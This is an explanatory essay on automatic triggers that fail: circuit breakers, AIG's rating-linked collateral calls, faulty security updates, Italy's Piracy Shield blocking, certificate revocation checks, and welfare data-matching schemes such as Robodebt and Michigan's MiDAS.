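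The two thresholds were two percentage points apart, and reaching the second stopped trading until the next day. The American rule of 1997 had almost the same design, with thresholds less than three percentage points apart, and officials at the time suspected that this had added to the selling. The present American thresholds of 7% and 13% are six percentage points apart, and neither closes the market for the day.

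Investors in China had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Shanghai's main index still fell more than 6% on 26 January, when the rule was no longer in force. So the rule probably sped up the two earlier falls but did not cause them.

### Do traders rush to sell near a threshold?

A rule that closes the market when prices fall to a threshold can push prices toward that threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. A trader who plans to sell today has to weigh the benefit of waiting for a better price against the chance that the market will close first. Suppose she expects to gain 1% by waiting, but would lose 5% if she couldn't sell until tomorrow. She should sell at once if the chance of a closure exceeds 20%. Her sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises the chance of a closure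 and gives the next trader a reason to sell.

If crossing the threshold triggers only a 15-minute halt, being locked in might cost a trader 0.5%. She then has no reason to rush to sell, even if the halt is certain, because waiting is still worth more. The magnet effect should therefore be much stronger near a threshold that closes the market for the day, as in China, than near the American 7% threshold.

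The best American evidence comes from four halts during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, all at 7%.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

In 2016 a committee advising the SEC cited the Chinese experience and proposed raising the first threshold from 7% to 10%. The MWCB Working Group rejected this after March 2020. It pointed out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and that after each halt the index settled at a level unrelated to 7% or 13%. The one member who had also served on the earlier committee agreed with the Working Group.

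Prices after a trading halt are weak evidence of whether the approaching halt caused a rush to sell, because the rush would happen before the halt. In March 2020 the index fell at least 6% on five days and reached the 7% that triggers a halt on four of them. A magnet effect, in which traders sell faster as a halt gets closer, would produce this pattern, but so could an ordinary panic. On 16 March there was hardly any trading before the halt to study.

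WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive selling in the minutes before halts. This is more direct evidence against a magnet effect, though WFE's members run the halts. By contrast, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy found that large price falls appeared to accelerate towards the threshold. Acceleration alone doesn't prove a magnet effect either, because prices reach the threshold only on days when they fall fast. A better test would compare these days with days of equally steep falls when no threshold was near, but the S&P 500 has fallen 7% during the day only 16 times since 1962.

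The 7% threshold probably doesn't cause much extra selling. The effect of the 20% threshold is unknown because no fall has ever triggered it, but the incentive to rush to sell is strongest there.

The working group also concluded that the halts had calmed the market. Price swings shrank after trading resumed, and every company in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But there is no record of what the same mornings would have been like without a halt. Some shares also did not become calmer. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that more than 28% of the companies listed on the two main American exchanges had at least one single-security pause in March, compared with 1.4% in January.

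### When a downgrade demands cash

A credit rating is a private agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The best borrowers get AAA, and each step down is called a notch. Many loans and financial contracts contain a clause that requires a company to hand over collateral or repay early if its rating falls below a certain level. The clause lets a lender get protection before the borrower fails, without having to prove that the borrower is in trouble. Lenders also copy each other's clauses, because a lender without one may find that the others have already taken the borrower's cash.

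In 2008, many of these clauses took effect together at the insurance company American International Group (AIG). Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products had sold large banks credit default swaps, which worked like insurance on bundles of mortgages and other debts. The amount of collateral AIG had to give the banks depended on the market price and credit rating of the bundles and on AIG's own credit rating.

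The first demands for collateral arrived in the summer of 2007. AIG argued that market prices were too low because hardly anyone was trading, and it could usually negotiate the amount. But according to a panel that the U.S. Congress set up to oversee the bailouts, AIG could no longer rely on its own estimates once rating agencies downgraded the bundles of debt and large banks reported losses on similar ones. By August 2008 it had posted $16.5 billion in collateral, according to ProPublica's *AIG's Downward Spiral*.

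These payments and losses hurt the third value, AIG's own rating. Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the three main rating agencies, lowered it in May 2008, largely because of a $5.9 billion loss on the swaps. On Friday 12 September, S&P warned that it might cut the rating by up to three more notches. AIG told officials that evening that its parent company had $8 billion in cash, enough for two weeks, but that a downgrade might require it to pay $18.6 billion within a week. That would leave it $10.6 billion short.

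On 15 September 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, S&P cut AIG's credit rating by three notches and the other two agencies cut it by two, according to FCIC's *September 2008*, a chapter from the federal inquiry into the crisis. AIG now needed another $20 billion for collateral and payments on contracts that ended early, according to GAO's *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011). ProPublica puts the collateral alone at $14.5 billion. More and more firms refused to deal with AIG, and the banks that might have lent to it chose to protect themselves instead. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, authorised a loan of up to $85 billion.

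S&P said it downgraded AIG partly because of the company's "reduced flexibility in meeting additional collateral needs." S&P was right that AIG was short of cash, but the downgrade worsened the shortage by increasing those collateral needs.

The rating clauses were only one cause of AIG's collapse. AIG had also lent out securities for cash and put much of that cash into mortgage investments, which it could sell only at a loss when the borrowers wanted their money back. AIG might well have failed without the rating clauses, but it would have had more than a weekend to look for a buyer or a loan.

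### The arithmetic of a trigger that feeds itself

Suppose that a company has to pay out an amount s, and that every dollar it pays weakens it enough to cause further demands of k dollars. The total is then

s + ks + k²s + … = s / (1 − k), if k is less than 1.

A first demand of $2 billion grows to a total of $4 billion if k = 0.5, and $10 billion if k = 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until the company runs out of cash.

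In practice k changes suddenly, because ratings move in whole notches. A company can pay out billions without a downgrade and then face many large demands on the same afternoon. Its records from the calm months would make the clauses look much safer than they are. A more accurate rating model would reduce false triggers, but it would not remove this danger, because the trigger here was accurate.

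The rescue of AIG ran into the same feedback. The Federal Reserve's loan added to AIG's debt, and by late 2008 that debt threatened to cause another downgrade and new demands for collateral. The Treasury therefore bought $40 billion of AIG's preferred stock, and AIG used the money to pay down the loan. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also lent $24.3 billion to a new company, Maiden Lane III, which bought the insured bundles from the banks in return for cancelling the swaps. Cancelling the swaps worked because it removed the collateral clauses. The government eventually made up to $182.3 billion available to AIG, more than twice the original loan.

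### What Dodd-Frank changed

Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation. Section 939A required federal agencies to replace every reliance on credit ratings in their own regulations with another standard of creditworthiness. Until the SEC changed its rule in 2015, for example, money market funds had to check the ratings of what they bought. They now have to judge for themselves whether an investment carries minimal credit risk.

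Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act reduced the effect of a credit-rating downgrade, because a downgrade no longer forces as many regulated firms to sell the same investment at once. But the section applies only to government regulations. Two private companies can still agree that a downgrade will trigger a payment, so the section would not have prevented the clauses that AIG agreed to.

Other rules have reduced the danger more directly. Since 2017, American regulators have required large financial firms to exchange collateral daily on most new swaps they trade directly with each other, whatever their ratings. These smaller, regular payments replace much of the sudden demand for collateral after a downgrade. The amounts still depend on market prices, though, and a firm that sells investments to raise cash can push those prices down, as also happens when crypto lending programs automatically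 sell a borrower's collateral. The international Basel standards require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the collateral they would owe after a downgrade of up to three notches. S&P cut AIG's rating by three notches, but the bank standard would not have applied to AIG because it was an insurer.

### A pause and a payment

A mistaken 15-minute halt does limited damage. Traders keep their shares and can change their orders, and exchanges can cancel trades that go through after the halt starts. In March 2020 the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had reached them after the four halts began. The CME, the main American futures exchange, halted trading manually after a telephone call, about a minute late each time, and let the roughly 4,400 contracts traded in those minutes stand. A halt can still hurt someone who has to sell immediately to pay a debt,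 and a full-day closure hurts more people.

A collateral call can in principle be undone too, because the other side has to return the money if the insured investments recover. But the company has to survive until then, and it may have to sell other assets at crisis prices to raise the cash. AIG gave up $35 billion of the collateral it had posted when Maiden Lane III bought the bundles. By 2012 the New York Fed had sold the bundles at a net gain of about $6.6 billion, so AIG's complaint about depressed prices was at least partly right, though Maiden Lane III had paid less than half of face value and could profit without a full recovery.

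## Blocklists and security files that computers obey automatically

A security company sends one file to millions of computers, and each computer acts on it without asking anyone, so a mistake in the file spreads as fast as the file itself. By contrast, only a few exchanges have to act on a trading halt, and their staff can see at once that trading has stopped. The security file may list harmful websites or describe what a new virus looks like. Attackers keep changing their methods, so a computer with yesterday's file may have no protection against an attack that began this morning. Cloudflare (2025), a company whose network filters traffic for many of the world's websites, called it critical to send out such updates often and fast.

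### Wrong entries that worked as designed

Coding Horror's *This Site May Harm Your Computer* described how Google used its dominance in search to protect people from malicious websites. Google put that warning next to any search result on its blocklist, and clicking the result opened a warning page instead of the site.

On 31 January 2009, someone updating the list of harmful sites by hand entered a single slash, "/", which Google's software treated as every address on the web. For about 40 minutes, it marked every search result as harmful, as Martin (2009) reported in *Google confesses to human error*. The Next Web's *Google Broke Because of Human Error!?* (2009) attributed the faulty update to StopBadware, a non-profit organisation. But Google's own explanation, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Labeled My Site* (2009), was that Google maintained the list and StopBadware only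 helped with the criteria.

The warnings did little lasting harm, because people could still type in an address and the labels vanished once Google corrected the list. McAfee's mistake the following year was harder to undo. On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company sent out a file, DAT 5958, containing a virus description that also matched svchost.exe, a program Windows uses to run many of its basic services. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) traced the false detections to computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. The antivirus program quarantined svchost.exe, and the computers restarted repeatedly, according to Microsoft (2010). Early estimates in Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* started at 30,000 machines.

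McAfee had tested the file in the wrong environment. According to the company's account in 404 Tech Support, an engineer had changed the test environment to match a government customer's computers, and nobody had changed it back. The company took the file off its download servers and issued a corrected one. But many of the affected computers had lost their network connection along with svchost.exe, so the correction could not reach them and someone had to repair each one by hand. An automatic action that disables a computer can also cut off the feed that would deliver the correction.

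### Files that crashed the program reading them

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon that runs in the core of Windows. The company regularly sends Falcon small files of patterns to compare with activity on the computer. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of one new type of pattern listed 21 values to compare, but Falcon supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no problems for months because every file had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value.

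On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a file that made its Falcon software check a 21st value against a specific pattern. The list in the computer's memory had no 21st value, so Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had run the file through a validator, a program that checks files before release. The validator was also written for 21 values, so it approved the file. This was a common-cause failure like those in Knight and Leveson's experiment, because the validator and the file were based on the same mistaken assumption. Falcon could have compared the file with the 20 values it actually had, but it had no code to do so.

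The file also went to all customers at once. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines, among other organisations. Falcon loads early in Windows startup, so many machines crashed again before they could download anything, and staff had to delete the file by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Falcon installations were online again.

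CrowdStrike added the missing check to Falcon and corrected the validator. It also began releasing these files in stages and let customers choose when and where to install them.

Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, failed in a similar way on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the failure. A program called Service Control checks whether each customer request is authorised and within quota. Two weeks before the failure, Google had added new quota code to this program, releasing it region by region. The faulty part of the code ran only when a certain kind of policy data arrived, and none did during the release, so the release never tested it.

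At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, restarted, read the same data and crashed again. Customers' requests failed because Service Control had to approve them.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. In one large region, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting copies of Service Control all read the database at once and overloaded it. *Incident Review* (2025), by GitLab, a software company and Google customer, records 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption. Google's public status page depended on the same systems, so the first notice to customers came about an hour late.

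Google promised to spread such data gradually in future and to make Service Control fail open. Failing open is sensible for quotas, because a customer who exceeds a quota for an hour uses only some extra computing capacity. But failing open on authorisation could let strangers read private files, so the designers of a system that makes several checks need to decide separately whether each one should fail open.

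The third failure occurred at Cloudflare, which scores each visit to a customer's website. A low score means the visit probably came from a bot, an automated program, and customers can block visits with low scores. The scoring software relies on a file of about 60 traits, called features, which a database query produces every five minutes. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The duplicates pushed the file past 200 features, the most the software had reserved memory for.

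Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic-handling software when both received the same bad file. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older one kept running but gave every visit a bot score of zero, so websites with a rule against bots turned real people away. Customers on the older version who had no such rule noticed nothing.

The cause was hard to find because at first only part of the database had changed. Every five minutes the query produced either a good file or a bad one, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, happened to go down too. They restored an earlier file about three hours after the first errors, and most traffic flowed again.

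Unlike Falcon, Cloudflare's newer software checked the file and found it was too big. It then stopped, although it could have kept using the file from five minutes before.

A crash on this scale at least brings in engineers within minutes, while mistaken enforcement may go unnoticed by everyone except the people it hits. Google corrected its list quickly because it had flagged the entire web. If the bad entry had flagged only a thousand small shops, the owners might have spent weeks trying to persuade somebody that the list was wrong.

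### Italy's Piracy Shield

Some website owners in Italy have been in that position since February 2024. Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, runs a platform called Piracy Shield to stop illegal streams of football matches. Rights holders submit the streams' internet addresses, which internet providers must block within 30 minutes. The Italian football league Serie A and the broadcasters Sky and DAZN account for most or all of the live blocking, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Victim Blamed For Piracy Shield Blunder, Warning Over Infiltration Risk*.

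The deadline is short because a match lasts about two hours, so a block that arrives the next day is useless. To meet the deadline, the law omits any check before the block. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues explain in *90th Minute* that submitters must attach evidence, which the platform stores, but neither AGCOM nor the providers assess it first. The submitter is legally responsible for its accuracy.

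This arrangement gives submitters more reason to block too much than too little, because a stream that stays up costs the rights holder money during the match, while a wrong block mostly harms other people. Legal liability should correct this, but only if the people harmed can find out what happened and prove their losses.

A submission can name a domain, such as example.com, or an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Many websites can share one IP address, so blocking the address blocks all of them. In the platform's first month, blocking a single Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. The platform had no procedure for unblocking anything at the time.

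Most addresses are much less crowded. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that almost half of the IP addresses on the security blocklists it studied hosted only one domain, and concluded that these lists cause little collateral damage. But a single crowded address can account for most of the harm. Suppose a regulator blocks 100 addresses with one pirate site each, and one of them also hosts 40,000 innocent sites. More than 99% of the blocked sites are then innocent, even though every entry on the list is correct.

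The best-known mistake began at 18:56 on 19 October 2024, when a rights holder submitted drive.usercontent.google.com, a domain that Google Drive needs to deliver files, for blocking. Providers blocked it as the law required. The platform removed the entry at about 00:20, according to Stucchi, but providers' systems had stored the block, and some users had no access until well into the next day. The stored blocks probably explain why accounts of the outage differ. An industry group quoted in TorrentFreak's *Tech Industry Urges EU to Halt Italy’s Overreaching Anti-Piracy Measures* said that everyone lost access for three hours and that 13.5% of users were still blocked after 12 hours.

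AGCOM's press release *Diffida a DAZN e richiamo a tutti i soggetti obbligati ad accreditarsi* (2024) announced that the regulator had formally warned DAZN to take more care with its submissions and evidence. AGCOM also had a whitelist of addresses that the platform should never block, but it did not prevent the block on the Drive domain.

AGCOM does not publish the blocklist, so Sommese and colleagues used a copy leaked online. Whoever posted it claimed the data was random, so the researchers checked the entries against lookup tools run by AGCOM and an Italian provider, and confirmed 10,918 IP addresses. In June 2025, long after the matches had ended, 98.6% of these were still blocked. The researchers found that the blocks had disrupted hundreds of legitimate websites and consider their figures a lower limit.

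Many streamers rent their addresses and move to new ones after a block, so the block then affects the next tenant. AGCOM had removed more than half of the domains from the list, but the researchers think it did so mainly to make room after the platform reached its original limit of 18,000 domains. Owners have been able to request unblocking since October 2024 and to look up an address on an AGCOM website since 2025, but they have to suspect a block before they think of looking.

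In France, the regulator has verified reports before providers block a site, and each block lasts for a set time. Sommese and colleagues think the time limit is probably why there have been few complaints there. In APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025), the Italian platform's critics also recommend time limits, along with blocking domains before IP addresses. A time limit would have helped nearly everyone on the leaked list and done the football league very little harm, since streamers earn nothing from a match that has finished. Blocking domains first would not have helped Google Drive, because the wrong entry was a domain.

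AGCOM has continued to defend the system. In December 2025 it decided to fine Cloudflare more than €14 million for refusing an order to block the listed addresses, though one commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voted against. Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance* reported that Piracy Shield had by then disabled over 65,000 domains and about 14,000 IP addresses. In *Standing up for the open Internet*, Nemeroff and Terrell argued on Cloudflare's behalf that the law capped the fine at about €140,000 because only the company's Italian revenue should count.

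On 17 July 2026 the regional administrative court in Rome rejected Cloudflare's challenges and upheld the fine. The judges held that AGCOM can give orders to foreign companies when the harm occurs in Italy, and that the law fairly balances copyright against other rights (De Agostini, *Piracy Shield, il TAR del Lazio respinge i ricorsi di Cloudflare*, 2026). Cloudflare will appeal to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court (Punto Informatico, *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*, 2026).

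AGCOM commissioner Massimiliano Capitanio summarised the ruling in Key4biz's *Cludflare ha perso contro il Piracy Shield e contro l’Agcom* (2026). He said that the national cybersecurity agency had validated the platform, that the whitelist protected it, and that the feared overblocking had never happened. The last claim is hard to accept because AGCOM had warned DAZN about the Google Drive block, and Capitanio had called that block a serious problem at the time.

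### When nobody answers the question

For years, web browsers had to deal with a different problem from a bad list: a source that sometimes failed to respond.

A browser trusts a website because an organisation called a certificate authority has signed a certificate confirming who controls the site's domain. Anyone who steals the certificate's secret key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The authority can revoke the certificate early, but browsers need a way to check for this. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser queried the authority about the certificate's status when it connected to a site.

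Most browsers loaded the page even if they got no answer when they asked whether its certificate had been revoked. In 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compared this to a seat belt that snaps when you crash. To use a stolen certificate, thieves usually have to intercept the victim's traffic, which also lets them block the query, so the check fails during the attack. It still had some value against attackers who could redirect visitors to a fake site but could not block their other traffic. Chrome stopped making these queries by default that year.

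Failing closed, or refusing the connection when the authority did not answer, also had drawbacks. Firefox had a setting that did this, but its maker, Mozilla, left it off by default. If one query in 1,000 got no answer and a person connected to 50 secure sites a day, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5% a day, so a working site would appear broken about once every three weeks. An authority's server would also become a single point of failure for every site it had certified, which would make it a good target for attackers.

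Slow answers also cause trouble. Before opening some programs, Macs check the developer's certificate with an Apple server, and they fail open if they are offline. On 12 November 2020 the server still responded, but very slowly, and programs on many Macs took minutes to open. Some people solved the problem by disconnecting from the internet. A system that fails open also needs a short time limit, or a long wait can have the same effect as failing closed.

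A better design let the website fetch the authority's signed answer in advance and pass it to each visitor. A certificate could include Must-Staple, an instruction for browsers to reject the site if that answer was missing. Firefox enforced the instruction, but Chrome did not. The answers stayed valid for days, so a short outage at the authority did no harm. But common web server software handled renewals badly, and few sites used the feature.

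Browsers have since moved away from live queries. Chrome receives a short list of the most important revoked certificates. In 2025 Firefox began using CRLite, a compressed list of almost all revoked certificates that Mozilla updates every 12 hours. Thieves can no longer defeat the check by blocking one query, because the list is already on the victim's computer. They would have to block updates from before the revocation until they finished using the certificate. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025.

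The other replacement is to make certificates expire sooner. The longest permitted lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days, so a stolen key is useful for six days at most, even if nobody reports the theft. A site that cannot renew its certificate eventually stops working, so the system fails closed after a delay. Proposals for AI chips that stop when their permission expires use the same principle. If a site renews a six-day certificate after three days, it can survive a three-day outage at the authority. A longer lifetime would give the authority more time to recover from an outage but would also let thieves use a stolen key for longer.

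### Spreading files more slowly and keeping the old one

In a staged rollout, the sender gives a new file to a small group of computers and checks for problems before sending it to larger groups. CrowdStrike now does this and waits after each stage to see whether computers crash or false detections increase.

The cost is that everyone else stays unprotected for longer. Suppose that one update in 10,000 is faulty and that a faulty update costs $1,000 per computer. If the sender releases every update at once, faults cost an average of $0.10 per computer per update. Now suppose the sender tries each update on 1% of the computers for an hour and catches 90% of the faulty ones. The average cost falls to

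$0.10 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = $0.0109,

a saving of about $0.089. During that hour, the other 99% of the computers lack the new protection. If an infection costs $10,000, the delay cancels the saving once the attack infects 9 in every million unprotected computers per hour. So it makes sense to delay a routine update and to hurry when an attack is spreading fast. These numbers are invented, but a security company could estimate its own from past faults and attacks.

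Even during a fast attack, taking a few minutes to test a file on real machines does little harm. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers almost immediately, so a ten-minute trial on a thousand of them would very probably have revealed the fault. But a trial reveals only faults that appear while it is running. Google's region-by-region release failed to catch faulty code because that code ran only on data that had not yet arrived. Google had treated only the code as dangerous, although the data determined what the code would do.

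The receiving computer should also check the file and keep the last version that worked. Falcon could then have rejected the bad patterns and kept using its earlier file. Cloudflare's software could have done the same, and would have lost very little protection by using a list of bot features that was five minutes old. Neither measure would have stopped Google's slash or McAfee's virus description, which were correctly formatted but wrong. To catch those errors, the sender has to test the file against things it must never block, such as popular websites and the files that Windows needs to start.

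If a computer keeps its old list when an update fails, an attacker who can block or corrupt updates can keep their latest attack off that list. A signed date on each file lets the computer detect that its list is getting old and alert somebody, but the designer still has to decide what the computer does if no update ever arrives. Antivirus software should keep using an old virus list because it is much better than none, whereas an old permissions file may still grant access to someone who has since lost it.

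Emergency controls need as much care as the files they are meant to stop. After the November failure, Cloudflare promised more global kill switches, which turn off a faulty feature across its whole network. ThousandEyes (2025) noted another outage on 5 December. Cloudflare's engineers were rushing out protection against a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. They turned off an internal testing tool through a system that changes settings across the network within seconds, which exposed an old bug in the code that handled kill switches. About 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes.

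## Welfare penalties set by matching one outside record

Most welfare agencies rely on claimants to report a new job or a move abroad, so they keep paying people who forget or choose not to. Another part of government often already has this information. The tax office has records of what employers paid, and the border authorities have records of who was booked on a flight. Matching two databases costs little per person and spares honest claimants from proving their circumstances again every year.

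The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays out £13.3 billion a year in child benefit and loses an estimated £270 million of it to fraud and error. HMRC expected to save about £14 for every £1 it spent, mostly through a new check against travel records, compared with the £3 the government usually accepts.

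Two databases can disagree for harmless reasons, and someone has to find out why. In Australia, Michigan and the UK, officials left much of that checking to claimants and penalised those who did not do it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The scheme's software spread the income evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared this average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference or repay the supposed debt.

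A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefit for the other half. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. She correctly reports earning nothing while on benefit, but the software counts A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of those fortnights.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, so over 13 fortnights the scheme would demand A$5,850 from someone who owes nothing.

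The tax record in this example is accurate, so better tax data would not prevent the false debt. Averaging only over the months on benefit would fix this case, but not one where the person works irregularly. Suppose a woman claims all year and earns A$2,000 every other fortnight. She is entitled to nothing in the 13 fortnights when she works and A$600 in each of the other 13, or A$7,800 in total. Averaging gives her A$150 in all 26 fortnights, or A$3,900, so half of what she correctly received becomes a debt.

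Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the robodebt scheme for the later public inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that income averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He had warned about averaging in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that the government couldn't possibly have used it.

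The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared such a debt invalid if officials had relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person earned a constant amount. Officials could still match data and ask for payslips when the records differed. Some of the 433,000 may have received too much, but averaging could not show which ones.

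Justice Murphy, who approved a settlement of about A$112 million in the same judgment, saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He preferred to assume "a stuff-up (even a massive one)" rather than a conspiracy. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), then uncovered much more. Its head, Catherine Holmes, wrote in the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that she had expected to learn how "such a patently unreliable methodology" became government policy, but that the many other failings startled her. In a statement issued the same day, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted her verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

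The new evidence let the claimants reopen the case and add a claim that officials had deliberately or recklessly abused their powers. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), he noted many documented deaths connected to the debts. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death. About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The average payment will therefore be below A$3,800. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers running the settlement expect to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

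SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This figure appears to combine the unlawful debts, the two settlements, and legal and administrative costs. If so, nearly three-quarters of it is money the government had no right to claim.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and treated a mismatch as evidence of dishonesty. In 2011 the state cut unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and set aside money for software to detect fraud, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. That software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began running in October 2013.

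When an employer's wage report did not match what a claimant had reported, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. Employers reported wages by the quarter, so the averaging problem arose here too. If someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then lost her job, averaging showed her earning $400 a week for all 13 weeks, including the nine when she earned nothing.

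Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to another fault besides averaging, a problem with importing data. Because of this problem, MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. Even complete wage data could not have proved fraud, because fraud depends on intent, which neither record measures.

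The penalty was four times the amount involved, so someone accused of taking $1,000 by fraud owed $5,000, including repayment. The state could also seize wages and tax refunds, according to testimony to the Maryland General Assembly.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in less than two years, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The often-quoted error rate of 93% applies to about 22,000 of these, which the computer had decided alone, as the Associated Press (2017) explained. The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). About three-quarters of all the fraud findings reviewed by then were wrong.

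Other counts differ. The Maryland testimony gives 40,195 computer-only cases, of which 85% were wrong. The University of Michigan (2024) estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, and reports that a $20 million settlement came after nearly nine years.

### Child benefit and missing return flights

A family generally has to live in the UK to receive child benefit. Because HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, it can keep paying for years after the family emigrates. In 2024 HMRC began sending claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which looked for people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

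The Home Office relied mainly on information that airlines collect before a flight, so a passenger who cancelled at the last minute could still appear to have left. Because the match at first covered only flights, people who flew out and came back by ferry, through the Channel Tunnel or across the Irish land border appeared never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC not to judge residency from this data alone.

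Sharna Vincent's family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but was too ill to go. Two years later she received a letter about the supposed departure, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. Simon Pilbrow and his family did travel, flying to Vienna and back through Heathrow for a five-day trip. HMRC still told him that it had no record of his return and had stopped his payments, according to The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

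HMRC had first tried the method on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. False matches affected only about 1% of the eligible families in the sample, but they made up 46% of the matches HMRC investigated, because only about 1% of the sample turned out to be ineligible. HMRC knew the travel data were weak, so before anyone's payments stopped, experienced staff checked its payroll tax records for signs of continuing employment and removed 527 people on that basis.

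For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff, who lacked the experience to do the early payroll check, so HMRC dropped it. The search also covered five years of travel instead of the planned one, which HMRC noticed only later. HMRC suspended each family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
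| Cleared by the payroll check | 527, before any suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Otherwise found eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 |

Of the 23,794 suspensions in the rollout, 14,156 (59%) affected families that HMRC later cleared. The spending watchdog's press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, gives the number of eligible claimants as "over 8000", a figure that seems to leave out those cleared by the payroll check.

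Stopping payments before asking any questions was a larger mistake than leaving out that check. Restoring the check at the start would have prevented at most 38% of the wrong suspensions, and 48% of the other 18,467 families were also eligible.

### Why silence looks like guilt

All of these agencies counted a missing answer against the accused. This also distorts their own statistics, because the only errors they discover are the ones that somebody proves:

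recorded error rate = true error rate × share of wrongly accused people who clear their names.

Making it harder to reply to an accusation makes the system look more accurate, because the agency records an error only when the accused person clears their name. Suppose that 60% of accusations are wrong. If half of the wrongly accused clear their names, the agency records an error rate of 30%. If the form is so long that only one in ten clear their names, the recorded rate falls to 6%, and the agency can claim to be right 94% of the time.

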